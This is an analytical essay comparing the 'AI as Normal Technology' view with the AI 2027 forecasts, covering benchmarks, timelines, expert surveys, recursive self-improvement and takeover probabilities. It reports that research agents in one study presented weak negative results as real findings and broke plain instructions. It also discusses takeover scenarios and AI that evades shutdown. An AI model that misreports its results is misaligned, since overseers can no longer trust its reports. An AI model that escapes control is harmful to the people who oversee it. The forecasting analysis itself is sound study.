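Even in 2029 the two groups may disagree about whether the world looks "basically" the same, since they already disagree about how fast people are adopting AI. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that each side grows more certain of its own interpretation as more evidence comes out. For example, a popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that two months is too short for people to change how they work, and that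 the number of users had apparently only doubled a year later.

They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. They take this as evidence of slow diffusion, but add that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. OpenAI partly overcame what had looked like users' slowness to change their habits by changing the product, as people who expect fast adoption would predict. This doesn't show that a similar change could speed up adoption in hospitals or courts.

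### Why shared predictions settle little

An event helps us choose between two accounts only if it is more likely under one than the other. Let *N* be the normal-technology account, *K* the AI 2027 team's account and *E* the event. By Bayes' rule, the odds of *N* against *K* after the event are the odds before it multiplied by P(*E* | *N*)/P(*E* | *K*). For the saturation of benchmarks, this ratio is close to 1, so the odds barely change.

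Two forecasters can agree that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 and still give it very different probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kokotajlo gives it a 40% chance, which would fit his median of 2030, and Narayanan gives it 2%. If it doesn't arrive, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6, which is mild evidence for Narayanan. If it does, the ratio is 20 to 1 in Kokotajlo's favour. Reaching 2029 without strong AGI would count even less against Lifland, whose median is 2035.

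Treating an ordinary-looking 2029 as a victory for the normal-technology view would overstate its significance, because the AI 2027 team said in advance that they thought such a year slightly more likely than not.

### What a benchmark score says about real work

The joint essay also records a disagreement that matters now. Narayanan and Kapoor think most benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure the ability people take them to measure. An AI that beats every programmer at SWE-bench's bug fixes might still be unable to replace a programmer. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The AI 2027 team agree that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They treat some tests, such as RE-Bench (seven problems in machine-learning engineering), as important evidence of how close AI is to automating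 AI research.

Kapoor and colleagues explain why benchmark scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. Benchmark tasks must be precisely specified and gradable by computer, and developers can train a model on exactly that kind of task. The model may then do much worse on work that is vague or has no clear finish. For instance, project maintainers would reject many of the bug fixes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests. But an agent may also fail a web task only because it met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. Large benchmarks also have to be cheap enough to run hundreds of times, so they rarely show what an agent could do with a week and several thousand dollars.

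*Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, cites a randomised trial by METR in which software developers took longer to finish their tasks when they used AI tools. The trial shows that AI tools can score well without speeding up work, but it used tools from early 2025, so it is little evidence of how today's would perform. At the CSET workshop, a successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, which is compatible with the trial because he was choosing the tasks.

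The size of this gap matters most in AI research, where a small gap would bring AI 2027's feedback loop much closer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and web access to answer each question and write a paper. The original researchers then reviewed the results.

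The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like the original researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

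This was a much harder test than RE-Bench, but it covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, also have a public stake in the answer. But reviewer bias can't explain why the agents broke plain instructions, including the limit on the papers' length, or why their own automated reviews never recommended acceptance.

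The result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, but it doesn't contradict AI 2027. In that scenario, AI masters coding before research, and even the superhuman coder of March 2027 has poor judgment about which experiments to run. The two accounts differ on how long AI will be good at coding but still poor at research. In AI 2027, the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher takes about five months. If agents spend several years able to do nearly all the engineering but unable to produce a good paper, Amdahl's law or the expanding pie will look like the better description.

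### The promised measurements

At the end of the joint essay, the two sides said they were continuing to work together on metrics that would show in advance which of the two futures was coming. One reader asked in the comments what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The reader also asked whether AI would still count as normal if it did 60% or 70% of AI research tasks while people supplied the ideas.

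Drawing on the CSET workshop, Toner and colleagues had already suggested tracking how large a task companies hand over to AI, how often people have to step in, and how far the models that companies use internally are ahead of the ones they sell. They also suggested watching whether researchers whose tasks AI has taken over keep finding new ones that it can't do, which would support the "expanding pie" view. Companies hold much of this information and release it selectively.

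Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, from engineering through running experiments to having ideas and setting direction. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They also warn that there may be little sign of progress on those rungs until shortly before AI can do everything, which would leave little time to react.

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which ran both the app experiment and the shadow evaluations, seems to be the closest thing so far to the promised metrics. Its 17 founding members have a range of expectations about AI and include Toner, but none of the AI 2027 authors. Kokotajlo is acknowledged for conversations that informed the project, and Carlini commented on the design of the first task. CRUX is therefore mostly one side's project, with some advice from the other. Neither side has committed to changing its mind if a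 particular result occurs.

CRUX does at least test the top of the ladder, and researchers can repeat the tests as models improve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced STABL, a new research organisation that will run such tests regularly. They say there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Two rejected papers from a single summer can show that there is a gap, but not that it is growing. Showing growth would require newer models to keep improving on the checkable tasks while the original researchers kept rejecting the models' papers.

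## Forecasts compared at the same later dates

Both sides think strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, but their forecasts diverge soon after. The AI 2027 team think superintelligence will more likely than not exist by late 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth of the kind that followed electricity and the internet. These forecasts cover many of the same years, so different time horizons can't explain the whole gap.

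### How the median dates have moved

A forecaster's median date for strong AGI is the date by which they give it a 50% chance of existing. The joint essay in Asterisk gives medians for three of AI 2027's five authors. The last column below gives estimated medians for two of them after an update in April 2026.

| | April 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 | Mid-2029 |
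| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 | – |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 | Mid-2033 |

These revisions are small compared with earlier ones, which Lifland traces in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026). In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, which suggests a median of about 2070. By the end of 2022 his median was 2027. It was still 2027 when the team began drafting their scenario in January 2024, but had moved to 2028 by the time they published it. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021. He moved it to 2050 in 2022, after AI did much better than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By April 2025 it was 2031.

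Kokotajlo's median moved by about 43 years in only four or five years. He may have learned a lot in that time, but anyone whose median can move that far should treat the current one as tentative. The team say they do, and that they have never been confident about a particular year.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the team had pushed back their forecast, and the *Guardian*'s headline said a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the "possible destruction of humanity". The team replied that some articles had compared their old modal year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by two or three years.

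Three months later the dates moved the other way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is mostly about an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because task length had been growing faster than they had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need from three years to one year.

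Their medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved forward by about a year and a half. The dates in the table's last column come from applying that shift to their January medians, which were December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again and added a new forecasting method. The new method starts from how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that this speed-up, minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If the speed-up today were only 1.04,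 which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it would take almost nine doublings and the date would be spring 2030.

The result therefore depends heavily on the doublings continuing, but not very much on how useful AI is today. The team also extrapolated from task length and from AI companies' revenue, and found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But each method assumes that a recent trend will continue, so their agreement is little evidence that these trends will last. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, thought the model was too confident. He gives a 60% chance that an automated coder will exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

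The August update also narrowed the team's forecasts, which now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it. They admit they hadn't been clear about this before. If governments hold AI back and AGI arrives in 2045, that won't make the new forecasts wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor make no such exception, and they count regulation among the reasons to expect slow change.

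### A conflict that lasts until 2075

In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs "at least for the next 50 years", or until at least November 2075, counting from the essay's publication. This is unusually definite for them, since they mostly avoid giving dates, but they don't say what they expect afterwards.

The claim conflicts directly with the AI 2027 team's forecast. Strong AGI does virtually everything at least as well as top humans, so if it exists in 2035, there can't also be many jobs that people do better than any AI. Since the two outcomes exclude each other, they can't both be more likely than not. The AI 2027 team say superintelligence will more likely than not arrive within a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor presumably consider their own expectation more likely than not too.

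Both forecasts cover 2035 to 2075, and both sides agreed to the same definition of strong AGI in the same essay, so different horizons or definitions cannot explain the disagreement.

The forecasts could conflict less if "many" occupations means only fifty of the thousands that exist, with AI doing virtually everything else. They could also conflict less if people stay ahead in physical jobs such as plumbing, which strong AGI couldn't do from the cloud, where the essay places it by describing it as "humans in the cloud". But Narayanan and Kapoor make their claim while explaining why AI that aces programming tests might not be able to replace programmers, so they don't seem to mean physical jobs. The AI 2027 team also expect strong AGI to transform the physical economy soon after it arrives, so in their view people wouldn't stay ahead in plumbing until 2075 either.

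The two sides' expectations compare as follows:

| By | AI 2027 authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | Superintelligence more likely than not | Gradual change. If strong AGI is already in use, their view has failed or stopped being useful |
| 2050 | At least as likely as in 2035 | People outperform AI in many jobs |
| 2075 | At least as likely as in 2050 | The same, until the 50 years end in November |
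| 2100 | Still no separate figure, but they say superintelligence will be built eventually | No forecast |

If strong AGI arrived in 2060, both forecasts would have been wrong, the AI 2027 team's by about 25 to 30 years and Narayanan and Kapoor's by at least 15. The forecasts do not conflict for 2100, because Narayanan and Kapoor think no one can reasonably foresee the end of a gradual route to strong AGI.

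This conflict is about how capable AI will be and when. A person could agree with the AI 2027 team about both and still think a takeover is very unlikely.

### Two reasons for giving the same low number

A forecast of takeover combines a forecast of capability with a forecast of what capable systems will do. Let *C* be the capability level that takeover requires and *H* the forecast horizon. Takeover by *H* can then happen only if AI reaches level *C* by *H*, so

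P(takeover by *H*) = P(*C* by *H*) × P(takeover by *H*, given *C* by *H*).

Carlsmith's calculation works in the same way but splits the two factors into six. For an invented example, suppose that three people, A, B and D, forecast takeover by 2050:

- A: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21
- B: 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015
- D: 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014

B and D both put the risk by 2050 at about 1.5%, but for different reasons. B thinks AI of level *C* would be very dangerous but probably won't exist by then, while D thinks it probably will exist and that people will almost certainly stay in charge. If B gives level *C* a 70% chance of existing by 2100, B's risk estimate for that date rises to 21%, in line with A's. D's estimate would be only 2% even if D became certain that AI would reach level *C*.

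A low estimate for one date could reflect disagreement with A about timing or about the danger itself. Asking the same person about a later date, or about each factor separately, shows which one they dispute.

This calculation assumes that B's second factor stays at 0.3, which is doubtful on arithmetic grounds alone, because the takeover also has to happen before *H*. Suppose B thinks any takeover would come ten years after level *C*, and that if *C* arrives between 2050 and 2100, it is equally likely to arrive in any of those years. Of B's 70% probability that *C* arrives by 2100, 13 percentage points then fall after 2090, too late for a takeover by 2100. B's risk of takeover by 2100 is therefore 0.57 × 0.3, or about 0.17, and it rises to 0.21 by 2110.

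A slower route to AGI could also change how dangerous it is. Researchers would have longer to work on alignment, and legislatures could pass laws and see whether they worked. In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework might remain helpful if strong AGI came gradually, but not if it came within a decade. But by 2090 the world might have far more computing power for a hostile system to use, and people might have forgotten how to run a hospital or an army without AI. It isn't obvious which effects would be larger, so AGI that arrived in sixty years wouldn't necessarily be safer than AGI that arrived soon.

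Narayanan and Kapoor resemble both B and D. Their 50-year claim implies a low first factor until 2075, at least if *C* is close to strong AGI, and their confidence in control implies a low second factor. Since they give no probability for either, we can't tell how much their low concern about 2050 depends on the 50-year claim.

### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked real forecasters about several different dates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023 with two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts on AI or related subjects. The concerned group were all such experts, recommended by people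 in the effective altruism movement and at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

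A takeover that left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count as a catastrophe on this definition, so these figures aren't quite estimates of takeover. They still show that the two groups disagreed mainly about the risk from advanced AI rather than whether it would arrive. The median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. If catastrophe requires AI of that kind, dividing each group's median risk of catastrophe by its median probability of such AI gives a rough conditional risk of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. At this capability level, the sceptics look like D.

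At a higher capability level, the forecasts look more like B. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people now have over other species. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". One sceptic said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because reaching superintelligence, becoming misaligned and killing everyone would each take time.

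The sceptics gave reasons why AI could beat people in 95% of fields by 2100 and still take a long time to gain power. Many important tasks might still need people, robots might lag behind software, and AI might run out of useful data. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned. Most of this is consistent with "AI as Normal Technology".

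But displacement is partly an outcome, not just a level of ability. A sceptic could think that AI will be capable of taking over in 2150 but that people will keep it in check for another three centuries. We therefore can't infer from the date 2450 when the sceptics expect the first factor to become large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues list the gap between the sceptics' two dates among the questions that still need research.

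### The thousand-year forecast

The groups came closest when the researchers asked about the next thousand years. These are their median chances that at least one of several bad outcomes will happen because of AI:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period to 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' periods add up to more than 30% because the median forecaster can be a different person in each row.)

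The researchers had changed the outcome as well as the period, so the apparent disagreement may not be only about timing. The bad outcomes included extinction, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. These counted whether AI acted on its own or people misused it.

The concerned group's estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider list of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times the sceptics'. Most of the convergence in relative terms therefore came from changing the outcome. Extending the period for the wider list to 3023 reduced the ratio further, to 1.3.

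In percentage points, however, the gap between the medians was 20 for existential catastrophe, rose to 27 for the wider list by 2100, and fell to 10 by 3023. On this measure, the longer period accounts for all of the convergence. Neither measure shows that the sceptics expect the same catastrophe as the concerned group but at a later date.

The sceptics' separate forecasts for 2100 suggest that they were often thinking of something other than takeover. They gave a 4% chance to a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI, compared with the concerned group's 2%. They gave a 0.02% chance to AI deliberately causing extinction, compared with the concerned group's 12%. If the sceptics' later risk has the same mixture, much of it comes from misuse that makes life much worse, and little comes from takeover.

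Even so, the sceptics seem to expect a dangerous period that peaks about a century after the concerned group's. They put the risk at 12% for the 22nd century and then at an average of only about 2.4% per century until 3023. Many participants stressed that they had little confidence in forecasts this distant, and a median from 11 people about the year 3000 deserves little weight.

The groups also differed about growth by 2070, a date much closer to the end of Narayanan and Kapoor's 50 years. The researchers asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year by then, a rate that would double the economy in about five years. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics. The lowest forecast in the concerned group, 15%, was above the highest sceptic's, 11.2%. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought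 it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, since they would be making so much money from it.

Evidence from the next few years may do little to narrow the disagreement, and the same is true of the predictions both sides share up to 2029. The most useful question the participants found for narrowing it was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to shrink their gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

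A commenter on the Institute's summary argued that the concerned group should treat their failure to persuade the superforecasters as strong evidence against their case, because the superforecasters were clever people with good records. Those records deserve some weight, but forecasting tournaments mostly score predictions about the next few years, and nobody has a record of predicting the next century. The sceptics also made their forecasts in spring 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 was released.

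### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (*Introducing LEAP*). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the June 2026 results. The median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expects it by 2050. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

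The typical expert's 2050 isn't directly comparable to Kokotajlo's 2030, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The expert gives that an 80% chance, and half of 80% is 40%, so the expert gives AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and reaches 50% somewhat later. The expert therefore expects AGI later than the AI 2027 team, who reach 50% by 2035. But the expert's chance for 2075 is between 40% and 80%, so the expert shouldn't be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's 50-year claim either.

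Experts are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on how important AI will be. The panel rates AI's impact on a scale that includes "technology of the decade" and "technology of the century", which could reasonably describe electricity. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" most likely grew from 38% in the first survey in summer 2025 to 53% in 2026.

The panel's members also forecast AGI indirectly, by predicting when more than half of the panel will agree that it exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue over the definition until 2045 should answer 2045. The blogger titotal discusses a related problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*: a forecast of what panellists will say differs from a probability that something will happen. The Institute conflated the two when it reported an earlier question, and later corrected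 its report.

The level that counts as AGI varies too. Under LEAP's definition, AI must do better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Under the AI Futures Project's, it must match the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard in each field but allows a few exceptions. In 2023, the sceptics and the concerned group were forecasting AI that beats people in 95% of fields. That may come much earlier than the other two levels if the last 5% of fields are hard for AI to master.

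Metaculus's definition of AGI includes a robotics test in which AI must assemble a detailed model of a 1979 Ferrari from written instructions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, argues that the definition is too strict because robotics is lagging, so AI might do most remote work before it can assemble the model. The review also argues that the definition is too loose because it doesn't mention long projects or new scientific ideas, so AI might meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. In 2022 a group of 33 superforecasters gave AI a 25% chance of meeting this definition by 2048. Some of them may have doubted the software, and others only the robotics.

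## Forecasts compared at the same capability level

The two sides expect very different machines in 2035, so comparing their forecasts for that year can't show whether they disagree about what a given machine would do. That requires comparing their forecasts for the same capability level, whatever the date. In their joint essay in Asterisk, writers from both sides made two such comparisons. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all.

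Both agreements depend on what people do after AI takes over one of their tasks. Before strong AGI, they can probably switch to another task that AI can't do yet. Strong AGI would also be better than people at switching, so it would take over the next task.

This reason doesn't depend on when strong AGI arrives. Strong AGI built in 2070 would also switch tasks better than people do, yet Narayanan and Kapoor limit their agreement to the next decade and say that their framework might survive a slower route. They don't explain why a slower route would be different. The most likely explanation is that they think strong AGI can come only from long use in the real world. A society that reached it in 2070 would then have spent decades adapting to weaker systems, unlike one that reached it in 2030.

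The word "deploy" is also ambiguous. In AI 2027, a company loses control of a system it uses mainly for its own research, while most offices work as before. If only widespread use counts as deployment, Narayanan and Kapoor haven't agreed that this situation would be abnormal. But a system that runs a company's research and cybersecurity is in use in the sense that matters for safety, so the narrow reading would exclude most of what they agreed to.

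Narayanan and Kapoor still doubt or deny four premises of AI 2027: that a laboratory can build strong AGI, that self-improving AI can get past external obstacles, that greater intelligence brings greater power, and that control won't be enough without alignment.

### Whether a laboratory can build strong AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor regard any kind of AGI as "a joint property of the system and its environment". For example, a model might do all the bookkeeping at a firm with tidy digital records but fail at a firm where half the rules are unwritten. On this view, developers can't finish strong AGI before releasing it. They have to repeatedly put a system to work, see where it fails and improve it, and each round takes as long as the real work does.

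"AI as Normal Technology" uses the self-driving car as its model of how AI improves through use. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which led to better cars. AlphaZero went through a similar loop when it learned chess by playing against itself, but it needed only hours. The cars needed more than two decades because their mistakes can cause crashes, while losing a chess game does no harm.

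AI 2027 treats today's systems as early signs of strong AGI and predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. One reader of the joint essay asked Narayanan and Kapoor why an AI should need 10,000 examples of complicated travel bookings rather than ten. The reader added that the world is already full of sensors and AI products, so real-world feedback may not be scarce.

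Part of this dispute is about what counts as strong AGI. Suppose a laboratory built a system that could learn nearly any job within a month of starting it. AI 2027 would call it strong AGI on the day its training ended, while Narayanan and Kapoor might wait until it had learned the jobs. We can compare the forecasts without settling the definition by asking whether a system that has never worked in a hospital or a law firm could become competent there in a month, or whether its developers would need twenty years of trial and error.

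This disagreement is about the same AI system, so it remains when the forecasts are compared at the same capability level. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system can be developed in a laboratory. The failures of AI agents at open-ended research in 2026 partly fit their view, because the agents did best at tasks where a computer could supply the feedback. But the failures don't show that feedback from the world has to be slow.

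In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people won't necessarily know whether anyone has built AGI, even afterwards. If they are right, both sides could accept the conditional agreements and still argue about whether strong AGI had arrived.

### Obstacles outside the machine

Recursive self-improvement, which Alexander treats as the crux, matters less to Narayanan and Kapoor because they think an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by redesigning itself. One example they give is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the harm from the delay. They also say that in law and scientific research, people compete so fiercely that they use productivity gains to outdo one another, with little benefit to society. If both parties to a lawsuit can write ten times as many motions, the case may not end any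 sooner.

They doubt that research will speed up as much as the number of papers suggests. The AI Futures Project reply quotes their discussion of a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects. Chu and Evans found that new ideas are less likely to displace established ones in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers already tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Alexander agrees that conformity could slow AI research but thinks the field is plainly moving fast now.

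Alexander's main reply concerns data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. An AI that learned as efficiently would need much less time than the two decades self-driving cars took. Alexander sees no reason why AI should never reach that level or should stop there. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and he asks how efficient it would have to be to learn about society from them.

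A teenager learning to drive in 20 hours is a weaker example of fast learning than it seems. One reader of Alexander's reply, who has taught adults to ride motorcycles, pointed out that riders steer in a counterintuitive way that nobody teaches them. They look where they want to go, and their bodies make the right movements. The reader suspects that people are born with the necessary circuits and only have to connect them to a new machine. If so, evolution did most of the training, and the 20 hours are poor evidence of how fast a system could learn without that inheritance.

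Data efficiency also helps with some obstacles much more than others. An AI that learns more from each patient might need fewer patients in a drug trial, but a trial that has to show people are still healthy after five years will still take five years. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers experiment freely on people and organisations.

Alexander also argues that a superintelligence could overcome such obstacles by influencing officials to cut red tape. But this assumes that the AI has already gained a lot of power over people, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it would.

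Part of the disagreement disappears when both sides discuss the same outcome. Air traffic control and drug trials can hold back the economy for decades without slowing a company that uses AI to improve AI. Narayanan and Kapoor need a different obstacle to self-improvement, and in the joint essay they name a lack of real-world data. The dispute about self-improvement is therefore whether an AI company can keep improving its systems without waiting for that data.

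Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is "achieved". They don't define "achieved", and definitions differ a lot. If AI has to do all the research on its successor, nobody had achieved recursive self-improvement by November 2026, but if AI only has to speed up AI research, companies achieved it some time ago.

### How strong the feedback loop was in 2026

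In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI progress would keep speeding up even if a company stopped adding researchers and chips. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last.

In their calculation, algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, so developers need a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same ability. Research effort also roughly tripled each year over the same period, so each tripling of efficiency seems to have required about three times the effort of the one before.

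If a company stops adding people and chips, any extra research effort has to come from better AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. They also estimate that each point has made AI research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. Seven points therefore raise the effective research effort a little less than twofold. The next tripling needs three times the effort, so it takes longer than the last one, and progress slows. If each point raised productivity by about 15%, better AI would supply all the extra effort needed.

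By this estimate, the loop was real but too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues say that it seems to be getting stronger and that their inputs are very uncertain. For example, one estimate they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, a year's progress would add about 15 points, which at 9% each would multiply research effort by more than three and a half. That would be more than enough to sustain the loop, so whether the calculation predicts that progress dies down or accelerates depends on one disputed number.

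They also describe two ways an acceleration could fall short. It could stop early because AI speeds up only part of the work, as in Amdahl's law. It could also stay narrow, because AI might keep improving at tasks that a computer can check, such as optimising code, but improve more slowly at the work that makes up most of the economy. Progress inside the laboratory would then resemble AI 2027, while change in the wider economy would resemble what "AI as Normal Technology" describes.

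In the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that no intelligence explosion was imminent. The economics blog Noahpinion, which published his post, summarises his reasons: AI can automate only short stretches of research, returns diminish, faster progress needs exponentially more chips and money, and progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas do think progress has accelerated, but they found that each gain has cost more than the last.

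Evidence against Naam's last point came in November. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting human researchers.

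The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and the slow period that METR used for comparison may have been unusually slow. The estimate drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), so some of the speed-up may be specific to Anthropic. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave outsiders having to trust METR for much of the report.

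Progress can also speed up without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to models that reason before answering. METR thinks AI assistance mattered less than other causes in late 2025 too. Neither employees' impressions nor measured output helps much in separating the causes. Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considers very weak evidence. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain.

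The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a twofold speed-up puts reality several months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, while METR's estimate is based on the models' capabilities, which also depend on computing power, so the two aren't directly comparable. If, for illustration, algorithms and computing power each contributed half of the earlier progress, and computing power still contributes the same amount, the contribution from algorithms must have tripled for the total to double. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its multiplier is about 2.6. That is between the scenario's 1.5 for early 2026 and its 4 for March 2027, so Zvi's comparison is at least reasonable.

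None of this shows that the acceleration is self-sustaining. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, but progress may still depend on computing power growing at the old rate, so Anthropic's progress might slow down if it stopped buying chips. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times and has no confidence in the conclusion.

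The finding about data is the one that challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expected a shortage of real-world data to hold back self-improvement. The challenge is mild, since METR's measure consists of tasks that are easy to check, where real-world data matters least. Their claim about deployment is unaffected, because METR studied how fast one company builds AI, not how people use it.

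### Whether more intelligence brings more power

Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI system matters for its power to change the world, and that more intelligence may not add much to that power. In many real tasks, some error is unavoidable because the outcome depends partly on chance. If trained people are already close to the minimum error, a smarter machine can do little better. They proposed two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests, and predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at either.

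Alexander agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. In 1980, someone looking for the limit of forecasting would have chosen professional pundits. Philip Tetlock then found amateurs who beat previous forecasters, and the site Metaculus later found ways to weight a crowd's forecasts so that the crowd did better than individuals. Humans didn't evolve to do well in forecasting contests, so it would be strange if they had ended up at the maximum. Alexander concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that its limit might be exactly where people are now.

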